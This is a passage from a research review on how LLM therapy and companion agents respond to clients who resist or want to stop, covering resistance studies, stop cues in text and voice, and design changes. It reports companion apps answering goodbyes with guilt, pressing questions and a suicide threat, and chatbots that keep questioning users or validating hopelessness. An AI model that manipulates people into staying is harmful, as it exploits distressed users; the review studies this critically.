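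The rules therefore suit the study of therapeutic moves that Baldo and colleagues set out to do, but they would suit a product less well. The therapist prompt addresses only the risk that the agent finishes too soon, so a developer who reused it would need to add instructions for what to do when a client wants to stop.

### More questions and explanations when a client resists

*When Clients Stop Following* (Qin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests what counselling models do when a client stops cooperating. Each simulated client has beliefs that certain topics activate. If the counsellor then says something that confirms the client's negative expectations, the client becomes defensive or avoids the subject. The client with the letters, for example, might expect criticism and withdraw at any remark that sounds like the father's.

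The researchers ran 19 models as counsellors with the same 30 resistant clients, and also with cooperative clients. Four of the models were general models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiniMax-M2.5), eleven were trained for counselling, and four were versions of their own system, STREAMS.

With resistant clients, the general models shifted heavily towards asking for information and psychoeducation (explaining how a problem or treatment works). If the client with the letters said, "I don't see the point of this," such a model might explain that avoidance keeps fear going and ask what the client felt on seeing the latest envelope. Either response can be reasonable, but the model still hasn't asked what is wrong with the exercise or offered to drop it.

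An automatic judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored every model on several measures, including a scale of cognitive therapy skills. On that scale, the general models scored higher with resistant clients (7.9 to 9.3) than the eleven counselling models did (1.0 to 5.8). All four general models also scored higher with resistant clients than with cooperative ones (9.33 against 8.52 for GPT-5.4). Ten of the eleven counselling models scored lower with resistant clients, which is evidence against the explanation that such clients give a counsellor more opportunity to show skill. Qin and colleagues conclude that the judge gives high scores to fluent replies that avoid the resistance. If so, a developer who used such a judge to choose or train an agent would reinforce that avoidance.

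This conclusion needs human ratings of the general models, which the study lacks. Four CBT practitioners rated only sessions from two of the counselling models and the four versions of STREAMS. The measurements are also not fully consistent. Qin and colleagues report that clients cooperated in more than 70% of their turns with general models, but also report explicit resistance in 43% of turns with DeepSeek and 52% with MiniMax.

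*Beyond Compliance* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) partly fills the gap with another simulation. The team rewrote Chinese counselling sessions to include resistance, then used them to train a small model to play resistant clients. Eight counselling models talked to 100 of these clients, and four professional counsellors rated the sessions. One rating, drift, measures how far the agent departs from useful therapeutic work, on a scale from 0 to 3 where lower is better. It covers templated replies, failure to address the client's concerns, and persisting with an approach, for example by asking question after question without adapting.

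| Model | Type | Drift | Average turns per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psyche-R1 | Counselling | 1.48 | 21.7 |
| SoulChat2.0 | Counselling | 1.56 | 17.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | General | 1.58 | 15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | General | 1.67 | 18.4 |
| GLM-4.6 | General | 1.75 | 24.4 |
| MindChat | Counselling | 1.81 | 32.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 2.02 | 21.5 |
| MeChat | Counselling | 2.08 | 43.2 |

Every model scored around the middle of the scale or worse, even though their prompt included instructions to look for signs of resistance, to respond by slowing down, validating feelings or changing strategy, and to avoid templated replies. A general instruction to adapt was evidently not enough. However, the rating combines several faults, so MeChat's 2.08 could come from stock sympathy as easily as from repeated questions. Liu and colleagues also didn't have human counsellors talk to the same clients,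 so it isn't clear how much a competent person would have drifted.

Three models appear in both studies, so the professional counsellors' ratings in one provide a rough check on the automatic judge in the other. For therapy skills with resistant clients, the judge gave DeepSeek-V3.2 8.33, SoulChat2.0 5.39 and MeChat 1.94. The counsellors also put MeChat last, but they rated DeepSeek-V3.2 and SoulChat2.0 equally on progress after resistance (2.05 each) and SoulChat2.0 slightly better on strategy and drift. The comparison is only suggestive because the studies used different clients and rating scales. But the judge was DeepSeek-V3.2 itself, which is another reason to doubt such a large lead.

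Neither study shows what an agent does when a client asks to leave. Liu and colleagues used another LLM as a moderator, which ended the session if the client expressed a wish to finish, so the counselling models had no chance to resist. They had no chance to do so in the sessions with a 40-message minimum either. MeChat's sessions ran close to the 50-turn limit, and models with longer sessions tended to drift more (a rank correlation of 0.62, though with only eight models). This looks more like a conversation repeating itself than an agent keeping a client who wants to leave.

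The two studies also judge agents by how well they work through resistance, which differs from respecting a wish to stop. Qin and colleagues criticise the general models for avoiding confrontation and count redirecting or confronting the client as useful strategies. By that standard, an agent that quickly agreed to leave the father out of the conversation might look evasive. Their clients may also not represent passive withdrawal, such as replies that keep getting shorter.

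One result suggests that choosing a suitable response is harder for these models than wording it. In the version of STREAMS that the practitioners rated highest, a separately trained model chose the strategy and GPT-5.4 only wrote the reply. This version averaged 4.31 out of 5 for how appropriately it handled resistance. GPT-5.4 was not rated alone, so it is unclear how much the separate model added.

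### Companies that gain from longer conversations

Companion apps offer LLM characters as friends or romantic partners, and most earn money from advertising, subscriptions or paid extras. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six of these apps respond to a goodbye. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with a character, and the researchers then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers classified each reply as manipulative or not, and agreed almost every time.

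| App | Carried advertising | Manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | 59.0% |
| Talkie | Yes | 57.0% |
| Replika | No | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | No | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | 0% |

Flourish is a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, and at the time it sold no paid extras. The overall figure of 37.4% excludes Flourish. With it included, the rate across all 1,200 goodbyes would be 31.2%.

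The apps rarely failed to detect a goodbye. The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About 20% pressed the user with questions, such as "Wait, what? You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" Only about 3% carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye. These made up 12 of the 1,000 replies from the five other apps, while more than 360 tried to keep the user in some other way, usually by referring to the departure.

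De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics keep people chatting. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye, and received one of six replies. After a neutral farewell, they sent an average of 0.23 further messages. After the reply with the questions quoted above they sent 1.46, and after one with a promise of "one more thing" they sent 3.60. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had answered a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, often politely.

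A company that counts messages would see these replies as a success, even though most of the people who answered were still trying to leave. But the same tactics can hurt the company. In a later experiment, they made people more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it.

Money alone doesn't explain the differences between the apps well. Chai carried advertising and had the lowest rate of the five, while Replika had no advertising and a rate more than twice as high. The characters may matter as much. The researchers talked to popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and an LLM playing a possessive lover may try to stop the user from leaving simply because the role calls for it. The audit recorded only what the apps wrote, so it can't show that a company designed the replies to keep people using the app.

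Chen and Hiniker found similar behaviour when users were not saying goodbye. They interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and 13 shared parts of their chats. Six of the 16 used general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok. Participants reported that companions ended each turn with a follow-up question. One Replika user recalled, "Every time I said something, she had something else to ask me." Another participant told Grok he felt down, then said its answer had made him feel better. Grok then asked him to describe how he was feeling now, although the conversation could have ended naturally there.

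One participant said that arguments with her companion used up her free messages, and she then had to pay for more. Apart from her account, the link to profit is the researchers' interpretation. The interviews can't show how common the behaviour is, because the researchers recruited some people who had posted publicly about their relationships, and participants chose which chats to share. In the most extreme case, a companion threatened suicide when a woman tried to break up with it. She had picked a character based on a mentally ill person in a book, which fits the explanation based on roles.

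Complaints about general chatbots are more relevant to therapy. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) used interviews, diaries and focus groups over six months to study 18 US adults who used these chatbots for emotional support. One participant said that "every chat ends with a series of questions." Another said that continued questions "really made me spiral worse", and that a later conversation with a human therapist resolved the problem. A third told the chatbot, "Stop, we're stopping the conversation. Don't ask me any more questions." It replied that it wouldn't bother them, and the participant was exasperated that it still had the last word.

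Vecchione and colleagues argue that weak options for disengaging help companies retain users, and that the burden of ending a conversation falls on people who may already be distressed. User retention plausibly explains the constant questions, since a model can easily finish a reply without one. It is a less convincing explanation for why an agent replies after a person types "stop", because a chat program normally answers every message, whatever the company wants. A reply like "Okay, I won't bother you" makes no request and is about as close to silence as that format allows.

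Training that rewards one good reply at a time can produce constant questions even if the company has no plan to retain users. Both explanations could be true, because a company may have little reason to remove a habit that happens to keep people talking. Interviews with users can't distinguish between them. Internal records of what a company measured when choosing between versions of a model would be much better evidence.

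### What companion apps can show about therapy agents

The farewell audit shows that an LLM agent can recognise a goodbye, the plainest stop cue, and still try to keep the person talking. Adding an end classifier to such an agent would achieve little unless the developer also changed how the agent responds to the result. The experiment shows that people often keep answering politely after saying goodbye. Therapy clients may do the same, particularly those who defer to a therapist, so a few more messages are poor evidence that a client wanted to continue.

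Results from these apps don't show how often therapy agents behave like this. A companion may play someone who is in love with the user, which gives it a reason to plead loneliness that an agent in the role of a therapist doesn't have. Flourish, the closest of the six to a therapy agent, produced no manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. But Flourish differs from the other apps in its purpose, legal form and lack of paid extras, and results from one app can't show which of these made the difference.

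The result for Flourish also covers only an easy case. The goodbyes were clear and followed a few casual messages, rather than interrupting a painful subject or an exercise that the client disliked. The researchers were looking for emotional manipulation, so they might not have counted a mild "How are you feeling about tomorrow?", even though it gives the client another question to answer. A therapy agent is more likely to prolong a session with such a question than with a stage direction about grabbing the client's arm, which one companion used. The question is also harder to object to, because a good therapist might ask it too.

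Many clients never say a plain goodbye that an agent could respond to. De Freitas and colleagues searched 20,810 real conversations with Flourish for 60 common farewell expressions, including abbreviations and misspellings. Only 11.5% of the conversations contained one. In the rest, people either gave a less obvious cue or just left. Farewells were more common in longer conversations.

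## What do text and voice agents miss that a therapist in the room can notice?

A client may sigh, look away or take longer to answer before giving up and closing the app. A therapist in the room can notice these stop cues, often before the client says anything. A text agent normally receives none of them, and what a voice agent receives depends on how the developer built it. The best recent audio models can identify many tones of voice but often respond as if they had only the words. Voice agents can also mistake a pause to think for the end of the client's turn. The missing cues may matter less than clinicians fear, because human therapists get similar results for depression by message and by video.

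### What reaches the agent

A text agent usually receives a message only after the client presses send. *Using a Secondary Channel to Display the Internal Empathic Resonance* (Schmidmaier, Rupp and Mayer, 2025) describes a typical example, an emotional-support chatbot that sent GPT-4o-mini its instructions and the complete conversation with every new message. Suppose the client with the unopened letters spends four minutes typing about their father, deletes it all and sends "not much really". Of this, the model receives only the final three words. A developer could also record how long the client took or what they deleted, though many clients would object to having their deleted text recorded.

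Many voice agents use one program to transcribe the client's speech, an LLM to write a reply to the transcript, and another program to read the reply aloud. *Listening and Mirroring* (Gomez, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used this design for a counsellor in virtual reality. The headset also tracked the user's face, head and posture so that the counsellor could copy smiles, head tilts and slouching. But GPT-4o mini, which wrote the counsellor's replies, received only text, so the counsellor could copy a discouraged user's slouch without its reply taking the slouch into account.

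Transcription can remove hesitations, background sounds and other voices as well as tone. In *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, Mangla (2026) ran synthetic phone calls to businesses and public services through Whisper, a widely used transcription model. Whisper left out the second voice in 35 of the 36 calls that had one, and 11 of 13 background sounds. In 150 calls where the important cue was the caller's delivery, hesitation or voice, Whisper transcribed none of the added "ums" or repeated words. The disengagement detector *HERALD* relied on faint cues that included "Hmm", so transcription can delete a stop cue before any detector reads it.

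Other voice agents use an audio model, an LLM that takes in the sound itself. The table shows what the model typically receives in each design.

| What the client does | Text agent | Voice agent with a transcript | Voice agent with an audio model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says or types "I'm fine" while close to tears | The words | The words | The words and the shaky voice |
| Sighs before answering | Nothing | Usually nothing | The sigh |
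| Thinks for eight seconds mid-answer | Usually nothing | Often an answer that looks finished | The silence, if the agent doesn't interrupt it |
| Deletes a sentence about their father | Nothing | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Looks at the door | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless there is a camera |

### How well audio models use tone

A model can take in the sound of a voice and still answer from the words. To separate the two, Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, asked models the same questions about an original recording and about a synthetic voice reading its transcript. The difference is the recording gain:

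recording gain = accuracy with the original recording − accuracy with the synthetic reading

On questions about the recording as a whole, such as the speaker's emotion or the setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.3% with the speaker's own voice and about 47.6% with the same words in a different voice, a gain of 27.7 percentage points. The 19 open models averaged 46.7%, with a gain of only 9.8 points. On questions about patterns within the speech, such as which word the speaker stressed, Gemini scored 75.4% and the open models averaged 33.5%. The open models gained only 3.1 points there, so they did almost as well without the speaker's own voice.

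The open models may encode the information without using it. Peng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of one of them, Gemma-4 12B. The classifier identified which of two stretches of speech had the higher pitch 97.9% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 49.4% of the time, no better than guessing. Further training raised another open model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, from 34.0% to 78.4% on the questions about patterns within speech, slightly above Gemini. Developers can apparently fix much of this weakness, so results for current models may soon be out of date.

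Li, Dong and Vesal (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?*, found a more complete failure when they tested whether seven audio models, including gpt-realtime and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could tell from a voice whether the speaker was in pain. The speakers had put a hand in ice-cold water, or warm water for comparison, and read neutral sentences aloud. The models' balanced accuracy ranged from 48.1% to 50.2%, where guessing gives 50%. When the speakers stated their pain rating aloud, the same models scored between 89.1% and 99.7%.

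A classifier that Li and colleagues trained on acoustic measurements reached 65.7%, and one trained on a model's internal activations reached 74.1%, so the recordings contained some evidence of pain that the models' answers did not use. A score near 100% is too much to expect, because pain may be hard to detect in someone reading a fixed sentence. Most models output "no pain" almost every time, but gpt-realtime labeled 85.0% of the pain-free clips as pain, compared with 6.3% when it had only the text. A therapy agent with that tendency could repeatedly ask contented clients what was wrong.

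Mangla's benchmark is closer to stop cues because it tests how an agent responds to tone of voice. In nearly all of its 183 scenarios, the same words call for a different action depending on the sound. For example, a caller tells a debt collection agent, "I can do forty dollars today. That's everything I have until Friday." Normally the agent should take the payment, but if the caller is sobbing, it should switch to a hardship review.

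The four leading systems identified the cues about as often as human volunteers did (0.77 against 0.79, after a correction for guessing), although not when the comparison was limited to cues that human listeners had validated. The systems often failed to act on the cues they identified. After correctly identifying acute alarm, such as panic or gasping, they still took the action suggested by the words alone 6% of the time. For quieter states, such as resignation, confusion or tears over a debt, they did so 52% of the time. The second figure is more relevant to stop cues, because a client who is giving up on an exercise is more likely to sound resigned than panicked.

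When a scenario stated what to do about the caller's emotional state, receiving the audio raised the leading systems' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.33 more than it raised those of a pipeline limited to a transcript. Without such a rule, the audio gave them no detectable advantage. On emotional calls without a rule, one Gemini model took the right action 40% of the time. This rose to 83% when Mangla added the rule and a written description of how the caller spoke.

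These analyses were exploratory, most of the voices were synthetic, and a call centre agent, unlike a therapist, chooses from a fixed menu of actions. Still, the results suggest that an audio model that can identify a flat voice won't necessarily respond to it. Developers may need to give the agent an explicit instruction, such as to stop an exercise and reflect if the client sounds resigned.

### How a voice agent decides that the client has finished

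In a text chat, the send button marks the end of the client's turn. A voice agent has to work it out, usually in two or three steps:

1. Voice activity detection separates speech from everything else, moment by moment.
2. When speech stops, a timer starts. If the silence reaches a set threshold, the agent treats the turn as finished and replies.
3. In some newer agents, a model also reads the words so far and estimates whether they form a complete turn. If they seem complete, the agent replies early, and otherwise it waits longer.

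According to *Everything Counts* (Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář, 2025), most commercial voice agents used only the first two steps. ChatGPT's advanced voice mode probably did too, judging by the documentation for its underlying software and complaints from users it interrupted during short pauses.

A voice agent that waits for a fixed length of silence before speaking must either interrupt people or keep them waiting. Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?*, measured this in six Turkish video calls between pairs of people, just under two hours in total. The calls contained 578 ends of turns and 633 pauses after which the same person went on speaking. The median pause lasted 0.50 seconds. To interrupt no more than 10% of the pauses, the agent would have to wait 1.38 seconds at the end of every turn. People normally leave gaps of only a few hundred milliseconds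 between turns.

Even with that wait, the agent would cut someone off roughly once every nine turns, because there were about 1.1 pauses per turn and it would interrupt 10% of them.

The simulated version of the third step has two waiting times, a short one (X) and a long one (Y). After X seconds of silence, the agent checks the model's score and replies if the words seem complete. If they don't, it replies after Y seconds. A pause of d seconds therefore leads to an interruption if

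d > X and the words seem complete, or d > Y

With a language model trained on Turkish conversations, the average wait fell by only about 0.10 seconds at the same 10% interruption rate. Bayrak and colleagues explain that people often pause after a grammatically complete clause and then continue, so the words alone don't indicate whether the turn is over. Suppose the client with the letters says, "I feel sick when I see them," stops for three seconds, and adds, "It's how he used to shout." The first sentence seems complete, so a model that uses only the words will probably trigger a reply during the pause.

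In some tests, facial features such as gaze and head position helped the system tell pauses from the ends of turns. A therapist in the room can see these cues too. However, adding them to timing information didn't help with speakers who weren't in the training data, and any new client would be such a speaker. The calls were ordinary conversations between six people in one language, so 1.38 seconds isn't a recommended wait for therapy. If therapy clients pause for longer, an agent would have to wait longer to interrupt as rarely.

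Voice agents that use silence to detect the end of a turn can treat any speech as a turn that needs an answer, even an "uh huh" that just shows someone is listening. Rudaz and colleagues found that people near a voice agent adjusted how they spoke because of this risk. In therapy, a client who mutters "hm, maybe" while thinking could trigger another question before finishing the thought.

### Why silence for thinking is harder

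In an earlier example, a therapist tells the client with the letters, "So the post still comes with his voice," and waits. If the client says "Yeah", thinks for six seconds, and then says, "I'd never put those two together," a voice agent that replies after 1.38 seconds of silence could have started another question more than four seconds before the client spoke again. A model that uses meaning to judge whether a speaker has finished might have replied even sooner, because "Yeah" is a complete answer.

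A longer threshold would protect that silence, but it would also delay the reply when the client asks, "Can you hear me?" The right wait depends on what the client is doing, and *Hear You in Silence* (2026) proposes that agents vary their silences accordingly. It distinguishes reflective silence, for when someone shares experiences or feelings, from facilitative silence, for when someone says something vague, contradictory or incomplete. Some of its pauses last one or two seconds and follow words like "but" or "maybe". In one pattern, the listener waits between 3 and 16 seconds before responding, roughly two to twelve times the wait in the Turkish study. When a speaker trails off, the listener offers a short unfinished phrase instead of a question, which leaves the speaker room to continue.

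A client who says nothing after "Yeah" may be thinking, crying, waiting for the therapist, or hoping the subject will go away. A therapist in the room can look at the client's face before deciding which it is. A voice agent without a camera also has to tell these cases apart, but the silence sounds much the same in all four unless the crying is audible.

Twenty adults each had four short conversations with the virtual-reality counsellor about moderately personal questions, and several said it replied before they had finished. One complained that it "started talking while I paused to think in the middle of a response". Another wrote, "I got cut-off mid sentence multiple times." The counsellor took an average of 1.54 seconds to begin replying after it had a final transcript, so a reply to the first half of an answer could begin after the user had started on the second half. This delay may explain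 some of the mid-sentence interruptions.

Gomez and colleagues argue that developers should treat end-of-turn detection as part of designing for empathy, because someone who pauses may be deciding how much to disclose. That seems right, and when this counsellor interrupted, it usually also asked another question, since its replies came with a follow-up. But the participants were volunteers answering set questions, so the study can't show how often an agent would cut off clients in distress, or what they would then leave unsaid.

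A text agent avoids the interruptions of a voice agent, but it can't tell whether a user who hasn't replied is still thinking or has closed the app. If it sends a reminder, it may interrupt the user's thinking. A pause button could remove some of the guesswork with both text and voice.

### What human therapists lose at a distance

Clinicians were worried that conversational agents would miss cues even before LLM agents became common. *Health Professionals' Views on the Use of Conversational Agents for Health Care* (MacNeill, MacNeill and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews conducted in 2021 with 24 Canadian physicians, nurses and mental health professionals. A social worker doubted that a chatbot could "hear a voice choking" or "see eyes welling with tears". A psychologist described clients who say they are fine but look as if they haven't showered in six days, and wondered how well computers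 pick up on such "faking it". Only two of the 24 had ever used a conversational agent for health care, so their views are informed expectations more than observations of agents.

A large trial suggests that human therapists do not do much worse when they work by text, as they should if non-verbal cues were essential. In *Message-Based vs Video-Based Psychotherapy for Depression*, Pullmann, Rouvere and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 850 US adults with depression to exchange written messages with a therapist or meet one weekly by video. From week 6, people who had not responded to treatment received both. The table groups people by the format they started with.

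| Outcome | Messages | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Responded to treatment by week 5 | 28.9% | 27.7% |
| Responded to treatment at week 12 | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| Disengaged by week 5 | 13.2% | 21.3% |

At week 5, average depression scores differed by only 0.4 points on a 27-point scale. Later results are harder to compare because most people had a mixture after that. The trial had no in-person group, but earlier research has found video about as effective as meeting face to face.

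Therapy by message alone may affect the relationship between client and therapist more than it affects symptoms. At week 4, among people later classed as non-responders, those who had only messages rated their alliance with the therapist (the quality of the working relationship, including agreement on goals) about half a standard deviation lower than those who had video. Among responders, the difference was small and could be due to chance. Perhaps seeing and hearing the therapist helps most when therapy isn't going well, but this comparison within subgroups is weaker evidence than the main result.

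Other research on alliance is mostly reassuring. *Responsible Relations*, a review of 23 articles on text-based therapy, found mostly high alliance scores. *Employee and Family Assistance Video Counseling Program* cites several studies in which clients rated alliance about equally by video and in person. But it also cites a sample of 30 psychologists in which those working by video rated alliance lower than those working face to face. This may be because therapists notice the missing cues more than clients do.

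None of this shows that a text agent can do without the cues as easily as a human therapist can. The therapists in the trial took between 15 minutes and 14 hours to reply, so they couldn't ask ten questions in ten minutes, and a client could leave a question until the next day without any awkwardness. An agent that answers within seconds removes that natural protection. The trial also excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, for whom a missed cue could matter most. And it measured depression, so a therapist could have missed many small wishes to drop a subject without affecting the result. (Talkspace, which sells therapy by message and video, was a partner in the trial.)

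### Feeling understood by an agent

People may feel closer to an agent that speaks. In Limbic's *Voice delivery enhances the therapeutic relationship between patients and AI therapy agents* (2025), 30 UK adults each had one short conversation with an agent by text and one by voice, with identical prompts. They rated alliance 0.56 standard deviations higher for voice (p = 0.005), though with only 30 people, the true effect could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.9. Two thirds reported a stronger relationship with the voice agent.

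Limbic sells a voice therapy agent and uses the result to promote it. Spoken turns were about twice as long as typed ones, which the company interprets as a sign of deeper disclosure. But most people speak much faster than they type, so they would probably produce longer turns even if they disclosed nothing more. The alliance may be higher simply because people like a warm voice or find talking easier than typing, so it doesn't show that the agent picked up more from the client's voice.

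Voice might also make repetition less noticeable. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Amanda* tested a voice chatbot for relationship problems with 54 people and reported less repetitiveness than in its text version. The two versions may have differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

In the virtual-reality study, the counsellor's words affected perceived empathy more clearly than its body language did. One version reflected users' feelings before asking a follow-up question, while a neutral version just acknowledged the answer and asked. Average empathy ratings were about 51 for the reflecting version and 44 for the neutral one. Copying the user's face and posture made no significant difference. One user called a neutral version "much more interrogative", although both versions structured their questions the same way. An agent that has only words can therefore still make its questions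 feel less like an interrogation.

Schmidmaier and colleagues tried to replace some of a listener's visible reactions. Their chatbot wrote a short inner reflection before each reply, such as "Longing for connection is painful." Half of the 188 participants saw these reflections in a separate box. The median rating of the chatbot's empathy was 74.0 out of 100 for those who saw them and 64.5 for those who didn't. The effect was small, since a randomly chosen participant who saw the reflections would give a higher rating than one who didn't about 60% of the time.

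In both groups, the model wrote reflections from the same kind of text and with the same instructions. The only planned difference was whether people saw them, so displaying them can't have improved how well the chatbot read its users. The result shows that a chatbot can seem more empathic without detecting anything more about the person. A developer who chose between agents based on empathy ratings could pick one that seems more attentive but misses just as many stop cues.

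## Which design changes help, and how well have they been tested?

Researchers have found two ways to change how often models ask questions or repeat themselves, but they measured the models' replies, not whether clients benefited. One chatbot for smokers uses a carefully designed classifier to detect when the conversation should end. Its developers tried the whole chatbot on real smokers but did not test the classifier separately. Simpler measures, such as a stop button or a limit on consecutive questions, are best treated as proposals for now. Making agents quicker to disengage also carries a risk, since one model became less likely to invite people to keep talking as they disclosed more signs of suicide risk.

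### Choosing a move before writing

A tool, in this context, is a function that an LLM can call while it prepares a reply, such as a web search. Baldo and colleagues turned each of their ten therapeutic moves into a tool and required the model to call at least one before every turn. It works like this:

1. The model reads the conversation and a description of each tool, which explains when the move is suitable and when it isn't.
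2. It calls a tool and fills in a short field. For a reflection, the field is a summary of what the client has expressed.
3. The tool returns advice on how to write the turn. For inquiry, this includes asking one question at a time and tying it to a specific moment.
4. The model writes the reply.

When the client with the unopened letters says that the envelopes make them feel sick, the model has to choose a move, such as inquiry or reflection, before it can write a reply like "When did that start?" The table shows the effect on the same three models, as a share of their turns.

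| Move and setting | Human therapists | Models without tools | Models with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry, continuing human sessions | 27.4% | 64.4% | 44.1% |
| Reflection, continuing human sessions | 56.6% | 18.2% | 36.4% |
| Inquiry, leading simulated sessions | – | 46.0% | 43.2% |
| Reflection, leading simulated sessions | – | 44.8% | 49.4% |

In the human sessions, the tools closed a little over half of the gap in inquiry and doubled the rate of reflection. In the sessions the models led themselves, inquiry fell by only 2.8 percentage points. That setting is closer to a real product, where no human therapist has written the earlier turns, so a developer should expect an effect closer to 2.8 points. With tools, the models asked questions in about 44% of their turns in both settings. Perhaps the tools mainly removed the extra questions that models ask when they continue a transcript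 of human speech.

Baldo and colleagues also compared the tools with the simpler method of putting the descriptions of the moves in the prompt. Without either method, the models' use of each move in the human sessions differed from the therapists' by an average of 7.83 percentage points. The prompt reduced this difference to 7.28 points, and the tools reduced it to 4.18. The benefit depended heavily on the model. GPT 5.6 Terra's difference fell from 9.26 to 2.18, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell only from 9.49 to 7.53.

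The tools differ from the prompt in two ways, so the comparison can't show why they worked better. They require the model to choose a move at every turn, and they give it writing advice just before it replies. The advice for inquiry warns against asking several questions at once, and that warning could improve the reply whatever move the model had chosen. A version that required a choice but returned no advice would separate the two effects.

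### Rewarding a change of moves

Zhan and colleagues retrained their two small Qwen models with a method they call MINT. It uses reinforcement learning, the kind of training that makes high-scoring replies more likely. In its most successful version, MINT adds the earlier reward for counselling quality to a second score, which measures how much the reply's tactics differ from those in the supporter's previous reply:

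D = min( Σ N(k) × log[ N(k) / P(k) ], 5 )

N(k) is tactic k's share of all the tactics in the new reply, P(k) is its share in the previous one, and the sum covers all ten tactics. This sum, the KL divergence, is zero when the two replies have the same mix of tactics. The limit of 5 prevents extreme scores. Zhan and colleagues first add 0.1 to the count of every tactic to avoid dividing by zero.

Suppose the previous reply to the client with the letters was "Anyone would dread that. What did the last letter say?" It contains one validation and one question. After the addition, those two tactics have counts of 1.1 and the other eight have 0.1, for a total of 3. The shares are therefore 0.367 for each tactic used and 0.033 for each of the others. Here are three possible next replies, scored with natural logarithms:

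| Next reply | Tactics | D |
|---|---|---|
| "That's a normal reaction. When did it arrive?" | Validation, questioning | 0 |
| "The envelopes make you feel sick. When did the last one arrive?" | Paraphrasing, questioning | 0.80 |
| "The envelopes make you feel sick. Falling behind doesn't mean you're careless." | Paraphrasing, reappraisal | 1.60 |

In the last reply, each new tactic adds 0.367 × log(0.367 / 0.033) = 0.88 and each abandoned one subtracts 0.08, for a total of 1.60.

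During training, the model wrote eight replies to each conversation. Zhan and colleagues rescaled both scores to run from 0 to 1 within each group of eight, then added them. The reply that changed tactics most therefore got a novelty score of 1, even if the client needed the same tactics to continue.

Zhan and colleagues tested models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 50 conversations between humans. An LLM rated each reply's empathy from 1 to 5.

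| Version | Stickiness, 1.7B | Stickiness, 4B | Empathy, 1.7B | Empathy, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 0.51 | 0.57 | 3.60 | 3.75 |
| Prompt that lists the tactics already used | 0.40 | 0.40 | 3.89 | 3.78 |
| Training for quality alone | 0.65 | 0.67 | 4.42 | 4.62 |
| MINT | 0.51 | 0.42 | 4.54 | 4.67 |

Compared with the basic prompt, MINT reduced stickiness by 26.3% in the larger model but did not reduce it in the smaller one. The prompt that listed earlier tactics had slightly lower stickiness than MINT in both models and required no training. MINT's advantage over that prompt is its higher empathy score.

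The empathy score can favor models that ask more questions, because one of the six ratings it averages is how much the reply encourages the client to elaborate. MINT raised that rating from 1.64 to 4.86 in the larger model and from 1.55 to 4.84 in the smaller one, which accounts for nearly three fifths of the total empathy gain in each. A MINT model apparently invites the client to say more in almost every reply and varies the rest of the reply. Stickiness is an average over ten tactics, so it can fall even if the model never stops asking questions.

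The novelty score also compares each reply only with the one before it, so an agent could alternate between questions and advice for an hour and get a high score every time. Another version of MINT rewarded using many tactics within a reply instead of changing tactics from the previous one. Replies that each use almost every tactic can hardly avoid repeating each other, and stickiness rose to 0.86 in both models.

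No conversation in the study continued past a model's reply, so no client answered one of these models. Zhan and colleagues explain that in a live test, distressed people would confide in an experimental system, and the researchers did not yet have the safeguards this requires.

### Would clients benefit from either change?

Resembling human therapists is a reasonable goal if therapists choose their moves well, but matching their overall proportions of moves is weak evidence that a model chooses well too. A model could reflect in 56.6% of its turns, including every time the client wanted practical help. Comparing the model's move with the therapist's at a particular moment is a better test. When the models had four attempts, the tools raised the match rate from 55% to 63%. But therapists disagree about the right response, and Baldo and colleagues warn that a more human distribution of moves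 isn't proof of clinical competence.

The case for varying moves is weaker. It rests on the common-sense idea that people tire of repetition and on a small correlation between stickiness and willingness to use an agent again. A client sometimes needs the same move several times in a row, such as when practicing a breathing exercise, and a novelty reward would push the model to abandon the exercise.

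Neither method addresses clients' clearest complaint, that the agent asks about things they have already explained. Both methods classify turns by function, so a question counts the same whether or not the client has already answered it. A developer could address the complaint directly by having the agent keep a list of what the client has said and check each new question against it, but this is only a proposal.

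Replacing questions with reflections can also go too far. *TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) used a simulated client to look for conversations in which three open mental health chatbots failed. Of the 67 different failures found, the most common type (19) was the validation spiral, in which the chatbot keeps validating a client's hopelessness without offering another perspective or a way to cope. In one example, the client says by the twelfth turn that they see no point in continuing, and the chatbot replies that their exhaustion is valid.

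The models were small, and a search designed to find failures can't show how common those failures are. But the tools from Baldo and colleagues moved models towards reflection and made them more likely to follow one reflection with another. A developer who counted only questions could mistake a validation spiral for an improvement.

### An end classifier in a trial with smokers

MIBot is a text chatbot that uses motivational interviewing with people who have mixed feelings about giving up smoking. Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers*, describe how it handles endings. GPT-4o plays the counsellor, and a separate copy of GPT-4o acts as the end classifier:

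1. The classifier reads the most recent exchanges while the conversation is under way.
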